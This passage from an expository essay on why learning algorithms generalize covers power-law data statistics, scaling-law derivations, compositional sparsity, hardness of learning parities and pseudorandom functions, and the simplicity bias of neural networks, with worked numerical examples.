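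Labelling images is different because the spectrum describes only the inputs, and uneven inputs alone do not favour any learning algorithm on unseen cases. Batterman and Woodward mention experiments in which networks fitted randomly labelled training examples perfectly but did not generalize to new examples.

### Common words and distant words

Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency in a typical text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. If a vocabulary of 20,000 words followed the law exactly, the hundred most common words would make up about half of the text. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) found a close fit in the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the different words occurred only once.

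Zipf's law ignores word order, so a shuffled book obeys it just as well. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how strongly text depends on what came earlier. They worked with tokens, which are words or parts of words. For two tokens μ and ν, they compared how often ν appears n places after μ with how often it would do so by chance:

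C(n) = P(μ, with ν n places later) − P(μ) · P(ν).

In a shuffled text, this value is zero on average for each pair of tokens. The largest singular value of the matrix, which measures the overall strength of the values for all pairs, falls roughly as 1/n^β, with β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and 0.94 for a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The correlation decays slowly. With β = 0.88, the correlation at ten tokens is still 13% of its strength at one token. If it halved with every further token, only 0.2% would remain. In the Wikipedia articles, however, this exponent holds only up to about 32 tokens.

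### A learning curve from memory alone

When researchers train neural networks on more data, the error often falls as a power of the amount of data. Hutter built a deliberately simple model of how this can happen. There is an endless list of items, each with a fixed label, and item i turns up with probability θ_i. The learner stores the label of every item it meets and makes an error whenever an item is new. After n examples its expected error is

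E_n = Σ θ_i · (1 − θ_i)^n, summed over all items,

because item i causes an error if it was missing from the first n examples and then turns up.

Suppose θ_i falls as 1/i^(1+α), which is a generalised form of Zipf's law. After n examples, the learner has probably met the items whose probability is above 1/n and missed most of the rarer ones. The boundary lies near rank n^(1/(1+α)). All items beyond rank r together have a probability of about r^(−α), so the error is roughly proportional to

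n^(−α/(1+α)).

If α is 1, four times as much data halves the error. If α is 0.1, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data.

When m items are equally common, the error is instead about e^(−n/m), which falls exponentially. The table compares 1,000 equally common items with an infinite list whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, for which α is 1.

| Examples seen | Error with 1,000 equally common items | Error with the endless uneven list |
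|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.9% |

The learner with the uneven list does well early because it soon sees the common items, but there are always rare ones it hasn't seen. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reports that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work independently arrived at the same formula.

Unevenness is a disadvantage if the goal is to learn every item. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) models a learner who infers word meanings from the situations in which the words occur. In this model, learning the whole vocabulary takes longer under Zipf's law than with equally common words, because the learner has to wait for the rarest words to occur. In a vocabulary of 20,000 words that follows the law exactly, the rarest word is about ten times rarer than it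 would be if all were equally common.

A power-law spectrum can produce a similar learning curve. Levi and Oz split the variation in an image collection into uncorrelated patterns and ranked them by strength. Over most of the range, the variance of the i-th pattern falls as 1/i^(1+α). A learner that has captured the r strongest patterns therefore misses a share of the variance roughly proportional to r^(−α). If r grows in proportion to the amount of data, this share falls as a power of that amount. But capturing the strong patterns helps predict labels only if the labels depend on them. If a label depends on a faint pattern, the learner needs enough data to capture it.

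Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, but he thinks it captures a true reason for the power laws. Its learner has no inductive bias, because it doesn't try to predict the label of an item it hasn't seen. Even if we chose all the labels by coin toss, which would satisfy the conditions of Wolpert's theorem, the learner's error on fresh data would follow the same power law. A power-law learning curve is therefore not evidence that a learner's bias fits the world, because the curve can come entirely from seeing the same inputs again.

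### Predicting how fast a language model learns

A language model almost never sees the same long passage twice, so memory alone cannot explain its learning curve. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the curve from two measured properties of text. One is the decay of correlations. The other is how much a longer context helps prediction. Let H_n be the lowest possible log loss for a predictor that sees only the previous n tokens, and H_∞ its limit as n grows. They found that

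H_n − H_∞ falls as 1/n^γ,

with γ = 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. Long contexts are too varied for anyone to estimate H_n by counting, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models. Several kinds of model gave consistent values.

Their argument has two steps. With P tokens of training data, chance alone produces apparent correlations of a size around 1/√P. A learner can detect a real correlation only if it is stronger than that, so it can use context up to a distance n* at which 1/n*^β equals 1/√P. This gives n* = P^(1/(2β)). If the learner makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining excess loss is about 1/n*^γ, so

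loss − H_∞ falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

The predicted exponents are 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for Wikipedia, so ten times as much data should reduce the excess loss by 35% and 28% respectively. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on each dataset, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within the uncertainty, over most of the range they tested. The result is strong because they did not adjust any parameter to fit the learning curves. But it covers contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and they do not know whether it extends to the largest models, which are trained on trillions of tokens.

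The second step relies on an assumption about the learner, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for shallow networks and for models that count short sequences of tokens, because these learners cannot quickly learn to use a long context. The statistics of the text therefore determine the exponent only for learners whose inductive bias already suits text well enough.

Zipf's law plays no part in this derivation, and other work suggests that it is not needed for a power-law learning curve. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, generated artificial data from layered rules and varied how common each rule was. When the rule frequencies followed Zipf's law, the learning curve for classification changed from an S-shape to a power law. For next-token prediction, the curve was already a power law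 when all rules were equally common, and Zipf's law did not change its eventual exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026), which reports power-law learning curves for random walks on graphs, without any explicit power law in the data. A power-law learning curve is therefore weak evidence that the data contain a power law.

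### Batterman and Woodward on deep networks

Deep networks often have more adjustable parameters than training examples, and can fit even random labels. The classical bounds on the generalization gap are then too loose to explain why the networks do well on new images. The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that the structure of the images is the missing part of the explanation. The bounds have to hold for every possible source of data, including those that make generalization difficult, while photographs come from a very specific kind of source.

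Batterman and Woodward start from a model by Ruderman, in which cardboard shapes, each painted a single random grey, fall on the ground at random and later shapes partly cover earlier ones. Two points have related brightness only if they lie on the same visible shape, so the correlation at distance x is proportional to the probability that two points x apart do. If the apparent sizes of the shapes follow a power law, so do the correlations. The picture is smooth within each shape and jumps at the edges, with the same mixture at every scale. They suggest that the usual training method favours functions that are mostly smooth, and that this preference works because it matches the images.

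The spectrum depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels, and they argue that these are not enough to tell a dog from a cat. A network also has to use higher-order correlations, which involve three or more pixels. With the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, they compared handwritten digits and found that correlations among three pixels separated the digits visibly better than correlations between two.

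Batterman and Woodward also draw on work by Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt, who studied the order in which learners pick up these statistics. In a small mathematical example, a linear classifier first used the difference between the averages of two classes, then their variances and pairwise correlations, and finally higher-order correlations. Refinetti and colleagues also trained networks on imitations of a standard set of small photographs. The imitations had the same averages and pairwise correlations as the originals, and some had higher-order correlations too. The results suggested that real networks learn in a similar order, though Batterman and Woodward call them "somewhat preliminary".

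They are wrong to take the power-law spectra that Levi and Oz found as a sign of higher-order structure because these spectra differ from the flat spectrum of independent noise. Levi and Oz also generated correlated Gaussian noise, which has no structure beyond its averages and pairwise correlations, and it had the same kind of spectrum as the photographs. Ruderman and Bialek do provide evidence of higher-order structure. In their woodland pictures, extreme contrasts were much more common than in a bell curve, even after they averaged over blocks of about a thousand pixels.

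The spectrum of a photograph records the strength of each of its waves, but not how the waves line up. If we shift each wave sideways by a random amount, the spectrum stays the same. The objects, though, dissolve into something like a picture of clouds, because an edge appears only where many waves line up. A learner that knew only the spectrum could still guess a missing pixel in the scrambled image quite well, but the image would contain no objects for it to recognize.

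Networks can nevertheless learn something useful from images without real objects. In 2021, Manel Baradad and colleagues trained vision networks entirely on images made by random processes, including one with overlapping shapes like Ruderman's. They found that the images needed to share some structural properties with real photographs but did not have to look realistic. This supports the view that general regularities help a network process images, though it still needs labelled photographs to learn which objects people call dogs.

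### Zipf's law from a random typist

The psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1957 that random typing also produces a law like Zipf's. Suppose a monkey hits one of 26 letters or the space bar, each with probability 1/27. There are 26 times as many possible words of six letters as of five, and each particular six-letter word is 27 times rarer than each five-letter one. An extra letter therefore multiplies a word's rank by about 26 and divides its frequency by 27. Apart from steps between word lengths, frequency falls as

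1/rank^(log 27 / log 26) ≈ 1/rank^1.01,

which is almost exactly Zipf's law.

This monkey is equally likely to type any text of a given length, so its typing fits the no-free-lunch theorems' assumption that all possibilities are equally likely. No learner can predict the next key with a success rate above 1 in 27. A world without any learnable pattern can therefore obey Zipf's law, so finding the law in a book does not show that the book has a learnable pattern.

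The other measurements are better evidence because they rule out a uniform distribution over images or texts. Independent pixels almost never produce a steeply falling spectrum in a large image, and random typing does not produce correlations between distant words.

The way data are selected may make the world look more regular than it is. Batterman and Woodward attribute the success of deep networks partly to the fact that few training pictures are halfway between a cat and a dog. Such pictures are rare partly because of what the animals are like and partly because of which pictures people take and label. Language models wrote the stories in TinyStories, so the statistics of those stories may partly reflect what was easy for those models to learn. But selection cannot explain all of the regularity, since Wikipedia articles and woodland scenes also show slowly decaying correlations.

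### From a regularity to a bias

A measured spectrum does not determine which inductive bias to adopt, because many different sources have the same spectrum. Expecting neighbouring pixels to be similar helps a learner on both a photograph and a scrambled version with the same spectrum, but looking for edges and objects helps only on the photograph.

Batterman and Woodward say that no ranking of hypotheses is right for all kinds of data. Their main example is data in tables, such as a bank's records of age, income and postcode. Neighbouring columns in a table need not be related, and the outcome may jump when a value crosses a threshold. They cite comparisons from 2022 in which deep networks did worse on tables than methods based on decision trees, which split the data at such thresholds.

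They also reject the reply that the networks' preference for simple functions is enough to explain their success on images. Even if those functions are simple by some standard, that doesn't explain why functions of that kind match the data. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make the related point that some theorems connect a small hypothesis class with a small generalization gap, but none connects the simplicity of a single fitted function with a small gap. Anyone who relies on that second connection is making an assumption about the problem, and calling the function "simple" does not justify that assumption.

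Our world produces tabular data as well as photographs, so the example counts against smoothness as a universally good bias. It does not rule out a more general bias that gives some weight to smooth functions and some to functions with thresholds, then uses the data to choose between them. Setting those weights would require knowing how the outputs depend on the inputs, which cannot be determined from the spectrum of the inputs.

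## Compositional structure and the cost of learning

Many researchers think that real target functions are compositional, meaning that they combine simpler functions that each depend on few variables. A network needs far fewer parameters to represent such a function than to represent a generic one, but whether a learner can find those parameters from examples is a separate and harder question.

### Seventy parameters instead of ten thousand

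If we approximate a function by tabulating it at ten values of each variable, the table has 100 entries for two variables and 100 million for eight. This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. Smoothness reduces the cost, because we can fill in a slowly bending function between widely spaced points. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, give the cost for a shallow neural network, which has a single layer of adjustable units between input and output. If the target has d variables and s bounded derivatives, and the largest allowed error is ε, the network needs on the order of

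ε^(−d/s)

parameters. No reasonable method can do with fewer if the smoothness of the target is all it has to go on.

Now suppose that a function of eight variables is a binary tree of two-variable functions:

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

A deep network, which has several layers, can copy this tree and approximate each part separately. There are d − 1 parts, so the total is on the order of

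(d − 1) · ε^(−2/s).

Ignoring constants, with d = 8, s = 2 and ε = 0.1, the generic function requires 10,000 parameters and the tree requires 70. With d = 16, they require 100 million and 150, respectively.

The proof also has to limit how much errors build up from one level to the next. The theorem limits the derivatives of each part so that the part cannot amplify an error in its inputs, and each part adds at most ε of its own error. The total error after three levels is therefore at most 3ε. Making every part three times as accurate reduces this to ε and raises the number of parameters from 70 to 210.

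The network does not have to match the target's tree exactly, as long as it contains that tree. For other arrangements of parts, the exponent in each part's parameter count is that part's number of variables divided by its smoothness. Composition can therefore help even with two variables. The function |x² − y²| has creases, so approximating it as a generic function with s = 1 takes about 10,000 parameters at ε = 0.01. Approximating it as a polynomial followed by an absolute value takes about 100, because the absolute value has only one variable.

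The figure of 10,000 is for a shallow network that must be able to approximate any smooth function. Researchers have proved only for particular compositional functions, such as multiplication, that a shallow network needs exponentially many units. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) show in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that a deep network can multiply 32 numbers to any accuracy with about 160 units, while a network with one hidden layer needs 2^32, or about 4.3 billion.

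Poggio and colleagues also tested which feature of convolutional networks matters in practice. Units in these networks take input only from small patches of an image or of the previous layer, and normally apply the same weights to every patch. The researchers trained two five-layer networks on a standard set of small photographs, one with shared weights and one with separate weights for each patch. Both did significantly better than networks without local patches, including one with five layers, so the advantage came mainly from using local patches rather than from sharing weights.

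### Physical reasons to expect small parts

Lin and colleagues argue that physics allows the functions we care about to be represented with relatively few parameters. A million-pixel image with 256 grey levels has 256^1,000,000 possible versions, and a generic function from an image to the probability that it shows a cat would need a separate stored probability for each. Yet networks with a few million parameters classify pictures well.

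Their argument starts with the probability of the data given their cause, such as the probability of an image's pixels given that it shows a cat. The negative logarithm of this probability corresponds to what physicists call an energy. In physics, energies are usually polynomials of degree two to four, only neighbouring things interact directly, and the same law holds at every place and time. Suppose a microphone takes 1,000 pressure readings. A general quadratic formula for their energy has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring readings interact, the number falls to a few thousand, and if the formula is also the same at every moment, it falls to three.

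Physical data also tend to arise in stages. In one example, about ten numbers, such as the density of dark matter, determine the fluctuations in the early universe. These fluctuations determine the microwave background, which mixes with radio noise from our galaxy to produce a satellite's measurements, about a trillion numbers.

Lin and colleagues prove two parts of this argument. First, four units are enough to multiply two numbers as accurately as required, so a small network can compute a polynomial that has few terms. Second, if each stage of the process that generates the data depends only on the one before it, the best inference of the data's origin can undo the stages one at a time without losing further information. The low degrees, the locality, the symmetry and the stages themselves are observations about physics and have exceptions. If some variables are hidden, or an instrument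 scrambles them, a simple energy function can become very complicated.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a small network can undo each stage, which Lin and colleagues call plausible but do not prove. A process can be easy to run forwards and very hard to reverse, as ciphers are designed to be. The theorem also does not show that the reversed steps depend on few variables. Batterman and Woodward object that, even if the useful functions are a tiny subset of all functions, the real question is how networks find them.

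### Every fast program has small parts

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, base their case on computation instead of physics. They call a function compositionally sparse if it combines parts that each depend on at most a small, constant number of variables, and if the number of parts grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. They prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this property. A program that runs for T steps can be rewritten as a circuit with roughly T · log T logic gates. Any gate with many inputs can then be replaced by a tree of two-input gates, for example eleven for an AND of twelve inputs. The gates in the resulting circuit are the small parts that the definition requires.

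They conclude that compositional sparsity is very probably present in all current learning problems, and that it explains the success of deep networks. In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, Poggio (2025) gives a version for real-valued functions at any fixed precision, in which each part has at most three inputs.

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) had earlier questioned whether real functions are like this. Its counterexample is a body moving under gravity, whose path depends on every other mass in the universe rather than on a few functions of a few inputs. This is a fair objection to the claim that there are few parts, but the definition of Danhofer and colleagues allows many. The pull of a thousand masses on a body is a sum of a thousand terms, each depending on the positions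 of two bodies, and a computer can add the terms two at a time.

The critique also points out that Poggio and colleagues conceded they could not explain why practical problems should be compositional. They conjectured that the wiring of our cortex imposes this structure and that language reflects it. If so, recognizing objects in images may be compositional partly because of how people divide up and name what they see.

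The theorem's generality is also its weakness as an explanation, because it covers every task that a fast program can perform, including tasks that nobody can learn from examples. The obstacle in those cases is finding a function that fits the data, rather than getting enough data. For example, suppose the learner wants a function of 100 yes-or-no features that a circuit of 1,000 two-input gates can compute. Each gate is one of sixteen functions of two bits and takes its inputs from the features and the other gates, so there are at most (16 · 1,100²)^1,000 circuits, or about 2^24,200. By the earlier bound for risk minimization, 3.4 million examples are enough to come within five percentage points of the best circuit on average, even though there are 2^100 possible inputs. But the learner still has to find a circuit that fits those examples among up to about 2^24,200 candidates.

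Other work extends the guarantees without closing this gap. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) contains an error bound for networks with no built-in tree, whose constant does not depend on the total number of variables. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito (2026) prove bounds for networks whose weights are limited in overall size. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) sums up the remaining difficulty as "existence is not emergence", meaning that a good network may exist without the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, ever reaching it. This method repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to reduce the error on a few examples.

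### What deep networks learn from a random hierarchy

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, measured how much data training requires. They invented the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial tasks that work like grammars, with rules that are drawn at random and then kept fixed. Suppose a task has eight classes and three levels, with eight symbols at each level. To generate an example, a class is replaced by one of its eight pairs of top-level symbols, chosen at random. Each of those symbols is replaced by one of its own eight pairs at the next level, and the same happens once more. The learner must recover the class from the resulting string of eight low-level symbols. Pairs that stand for the same symbol are synonyms, and no pair stands for two symbols.

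Deep networks learned such tasks from about

n_c · m^L examples,

where n_c is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms and L the number of levels. "Learned" here means that the error fell below a tenth of that of random guessing. In the example above, this is 8 · 8³ = 4,096 out of 16.8 million possible strings. If the strings are twice as long, there are 281 trillion of them, but the network needs only eight times as many examples.

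Networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible strings, even to reach a much easier target. The main experiment used strings only four symbols long and varied the number of distinct symbols, so the exponential growth with length is an extrapolation. Depth alone was not enough, because deep networks also did badly when trained in a way that left their internal features almost unchanged.

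The deep networks succeed because each pair of symbols is, by itself, weakly correlated with the class. With random rules, a given pair in a given position is slightly more common in some classes than in others, and synonyms have exactly the same class frequencies, so a learner can find synonyms by counting. With v symbols, the frequencies of different pairs vary by a relative amount of about √(mv / m^L), while chance fluctuations in P examples are about √(n_c · mv / P). The two are equal when P = n_c · m^L, which is the number of examples the networks needed. Smoothness cannot explain their success, since changing one symbol can change the class.

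To check this explanation, the researchers swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. The swaps stopped affecting the activity at about the number of examples where the error fell. The researchers then built tasks with the same hierarchy but chose the rules so that every pair was equally common in every class. Deep networks did little better than guessing on these tasks, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. The targets were still made of small parts, and the networks had the right depth, but the individual parts no longer provided any information about the class.

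It is unclear how closely real data resemble the first kind of task. For a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, and so estimate that learning takes roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples. Modern networks need a comparable number. But nobody has measured the synonyms in photographs, and the estimated range is wide enough to fit many results.

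### Parities and pseudorandom functions

The simplest task without such clues is parity, where the label records whether the number of 1s among certain features is odd. Suppose ten features out of a hundred matter. Nine two-input gates can compute the label, so the function has a tiny circuit and low Kolmogorov complexity. But if the inputs are random, a hypothesis that includes nine of the right features and omits the tenth is correct half the time, the same as one that includes none of them. Gradient descent therefore has almost no signal to guide it towards the right set, and there are about 17 trillion sets of ten features to try.

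Parity is easy for a learner designed for it. Each correctly labelled example gives an equation about which features affect the label, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Slightly more than a hundred random examples are usually enough to solve the equations. This method fails if a constant share of the labels is wrong, and no efficient replacement is known.

Cryptography provides functions that no efficient learner can learn. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, meaning a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Anyone with a pseudorandom function's short secret key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish it from a function chosen uniformly from all possible functions, even if the procedure can choose which inputs to see.

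Therefore, no efficient learner can predict the function's unseen outputs noticeably better than chance. If one could, we could use it to distinguish the function from a uniformly random one, because the no-free-lunch theorem limits every learner to chance on a uniformly random function. For learners with limited computing time, a function with a 128-bit key can thus be as unpredictable as one with no pattern.

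The construction is compositional. A small routine turns a key into two new keys, the first bit of the input selects one of them, and this repeats for each remaining bit. Compositional sparsity therefore does not guarantee that a function can be learned efficiently from its inputs and outputs, as Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge. The result depends on the unproved but widely accepted assumption that one-way functions exist. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant later reached similar conclusions for simpler classes, including Boolean formulas and finite automata, by assuming that problems such as factoring large numbers are hard.

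With unlimited time, a learner could try every key and keep the one that fits. Solomonoff's mixture would lose, in total, little more than 128 bits plus the length of the program that uses the key. But a computer that tested a trillion keys per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. A preference for short programs has no practical use here because the short program is too hard to find.

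### Targets that can be learned in steps

Some compositional functions can be learned because their simpler parts show up in the data before the harder ones. Danhofer and colleagues point to staircase functions, which Emmanuel Abbe and others introduced in 2021. With features that are 1 or −1, an example is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀.

The last term is a parity of ten features, and by itself it would be as hard to find as the one above. But x₁ is correlated with the output, so a learner can find it by checking the hundred features one at a time. It can then look for a product of x₁ and one other feature, which leaves 99 candidates, and continue in the same way. The whole search takes at most 955 checks instead of 17 trillion. Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent can learn such functions in polynomial time if it trains a specially designed network layer by layer. It is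 less clear how far this carries over to ordinary networks and training.

A hard function can also become easy to learn if the training data includes intermediate results. If each example of a parity shows the running answer after every relevant feature, the learner only has to learn the four cases of combining two bits. Danhofer and colleagues observe that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if there is training data for each of its parts. They suggest that this helps explain language models, because people often write down their reasoning steps as well as the answer. A learner may also acquire useful parts from earlier tasks through meta-learning.

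Poggio makes the stronger claim that efficient computability also leads to efficient optimization, through a hierarchical search over the parts. He does not prove this, and if one-way functions exist, it cannot be true in general for learning from inputs and outputs alone.

A bias towards compositional functions is therefore useful only where the data reveal some of the parts separately. Many natural tasks seem to be like this. An ear is some evidence of a dog even when the rest of the animal is hidden, and nearby words in a text are correlated. Encrypted messages are an exception, but no efficient learner can predict them without the key, whatever its bias, so they are not evidence against a compositional bias in particular.

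## The preference of neural networks for simple functions

A neural network's hypothesis class contains every function that some setting of its weights can compute. For large networks, this class is so rich that its size cannot explain why they do well on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained ordinary image networks on a standard collection of photographs after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new pictures. When trained on the true labels, the same networks fitted their training data and also had a low error on new pictures.

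Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label experiment undermines one possible defence, that training reaches only a small part of the hypothesis class. In a small class, every function's error on the training data is probably close to its true error. Nobody can predict random labels, so the networks should then have had a high training error too, but they did not. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual devices for discouraging complicated solutions, and accuracy on new pictures fell only slightly. An explanation of that accuracy must therefore include the network's inductive bias, which is whatever makes training settle on one function that fits the data rather than another.

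### A prior made of random weights

Training starts from random weights. Each setting of the weights determines one function, so drawing weights at random also draws a function at random. The probabilities of drawing each function form a prior, which is uneven because some functions correspond to many more settings than others.

The prior of a single unit with two inputs, each −1 or 1, is easy to work out. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a third number b, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose all three numbers are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. If b is larger than the two weights combined, ignoring signs, the unit gives the same output for every input. If one weight is larger than the other two numbers combined, the unit copies or reverses that weight's input. The two constant functions and the four that copy or reverse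 an input each have a probability of 10.8%. Eight others, such as "both inputs are 1", have 4.4% each. The last two, "the inputs are equal" and "the inputs differ", have zero probability because the unit can't compute them. An even prior would give each of the sixteen functions 6.25%.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured the prior of a whole network. Each input had seven yes-or-no features, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions. The network had ten layers of forty units, enough to compute any of these functions. They drew its weights at random 100 million times and each time wrote the resulting function as a string of 128 bits. They estimated each string's Kolmogorov complexity with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by replacing repeated pieces with references to earlier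 ones.

With the usual spread of initial weights, the probability of a function fell roughly as

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

If the bias were slightly weaker, with the probability falling as 2^(−0.8K) instead, the functions of complexity 120 would together be 2^20, or about a million, times as probable as those of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by making the spread of the initial weights eight times as wide. This makes this kind of network chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number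 of complex ones.

They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fit every training label, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias made many more mistakes. It typically found functions more complex than the target, while the standard network typically found simpler ones. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that chose uniformly at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the data did no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorems require.

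To separate the effect of the prior from that of training, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome with Bayes' rule. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For an error of 10% and 64 examples, this is about one in 850. Multiplying these probabilities by the prior gave a good prediction of the complexity of the trained networks' functions. Most of the bias in this experiment was therefore present before training began. They do not rule out that training adds useful biases, especially in large networks that learn new internal features.

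The results on images were similar but less conclusive. Wider initial weights increased the error on handwritten digits and small photographs. The advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank when the researchers replaced a quarter or half of the digit labels with wrong ones. However, they could not repeat the Bayesian calculation on problems of this size, and the wider weights might have harmed the networks in some other way.

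### Compressing the labels of real datasets

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that real datasets from very different fields have low complexity, that neural networks are biased toward low complexity, and that one kind of learner can therefore work in most fields.

They start with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Suppose someone draws n labels at random from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average log loss on those labels, in bits, of at least

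log₂ C − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n,

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier and c is a constant. To prove this, they use the classifier to compress the labels. Labels that it considers probable get short codes, so the total length of the codes is about equal to its total loss. The codes and the classifier's program together describe all the labels, and random labels almost never have a description much shorter than n log₂ C bits. A classifier with a low loss must therefore have a long program.

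If a 10,000-bit classifier predicts a million random yes-or-no labels, its loss is at least about 0.99 bits per label, ignoring the constant, compared with 1 bit for guessing. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one also covers labels that the classifier was trained on. It is consistent with the random-label experiment because a network with millions of weights can store the labels.

Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training labels, which take about 166,000 bits to list. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks that could be stored compactly, then added up the bits for the weights, for the code (about 2.5 kilobytes) and for correcting the network's predictions. The total was far shorter than the plain list. The same method compressed the labels of most of the data tables they tried from other fields. They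 also compressed a collection of product reviews to 393 megabytes with an ordinary compression program, but only to 837 megabytes after shuffling it.

These results rule out uniformly random data, but they are consistent with many different priors. A better test of whether fields share a structure is to apply a network designed for one field to data from another. Goldblum and colleagues converted tables of data from fields such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images, with each feature as a pixel, and trained a small image network on them. The network predicted the labels well, even though it was designed to find patterns among neighbouring pixels and the neighbours in these images had no particular relation to each other.

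They also computed a guarantee for these networks, using the finite-class bound with K · ln 2 in place of the logarithm of the class size, where K is the network's compressed length in bits. For a network that compresses to 2,000 bits and is trained on 50,000 examples, the true error is, with 99% confidence, at most 11.8 percentage points above the training error. In their experiments the guaranteed error was close to the test error, so they attribute the networks' success almost entirely to a preference for simple functions. But their training method left only 250 to 2,000 adjustable numbers. The bound therefore shows that simple functions fit the tables, but not that ordinary training would have chosen them. A network can also do well on a table without doing as well as methods based on decision trees.

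Practitioners usually choose a small network for a small dataset and a large one for a large dataset. For their last argument, Goldblum and colleagues instead mixed the outputs of a small network, GoogLeNet, and a large one, ViT, with a penalty for relying on the large one. The table gives the accuracies on two small collections of photographs and on a much larger one, ImageNet.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
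|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Mixture | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The mixture matched the better network on two collections and was three points behind it on the third. This supports the view that a preference can replace a choice people usually make by hand, at least when the choice is between two networks for photographs.

### Simple sequences and impossible languages

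Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas that used addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned sequences probabilities that fell exponentially with this complexity, much as in Solomonoff's prior. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did.

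GPT-3 had already been trained on vast amounts of text, so it could have learned this preference from the data. To check, the researchers gave GPT-2, an earlier model, random weights and used it to generate binary strings without training it. They measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Among strings of length ten, simple ones were far more common than if all strings were equally likely.

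For strings of length 100, the average complexity was 98.36 under a uniform distribution and 98.00 for the smallest untrained GPT-2. With 100,000 strings from each source, this difference is far too large to be chance, but it is tiny. It would arise if one string in 270 repeated a single symbol and the rest were uniformly random. After training on text, the same model's average was 60.81, and the largest GPT-2's was 46.34. Random weights therefore favour simple strings, but nearly all of a trained language model's preference for them comes from its training data.

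A preference for repetition is weak evidence about whether the models' bias suits human language. Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn real languages no more easily than languages no human could acquire. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, and others placed a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, though the difference was small for the rule about verb endings.

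Random shuffling destroys information, so any learner would predict the shuffled text less well. A fixed shuffle that depends only on the length of the sentence is more informative because it can be undone, so an ideal predictor would have the same total loss on the shuffled text as on English. GPT-2 did worse on text shuffled this way, which reveals a bias, perhaps towards relations between nearby words.

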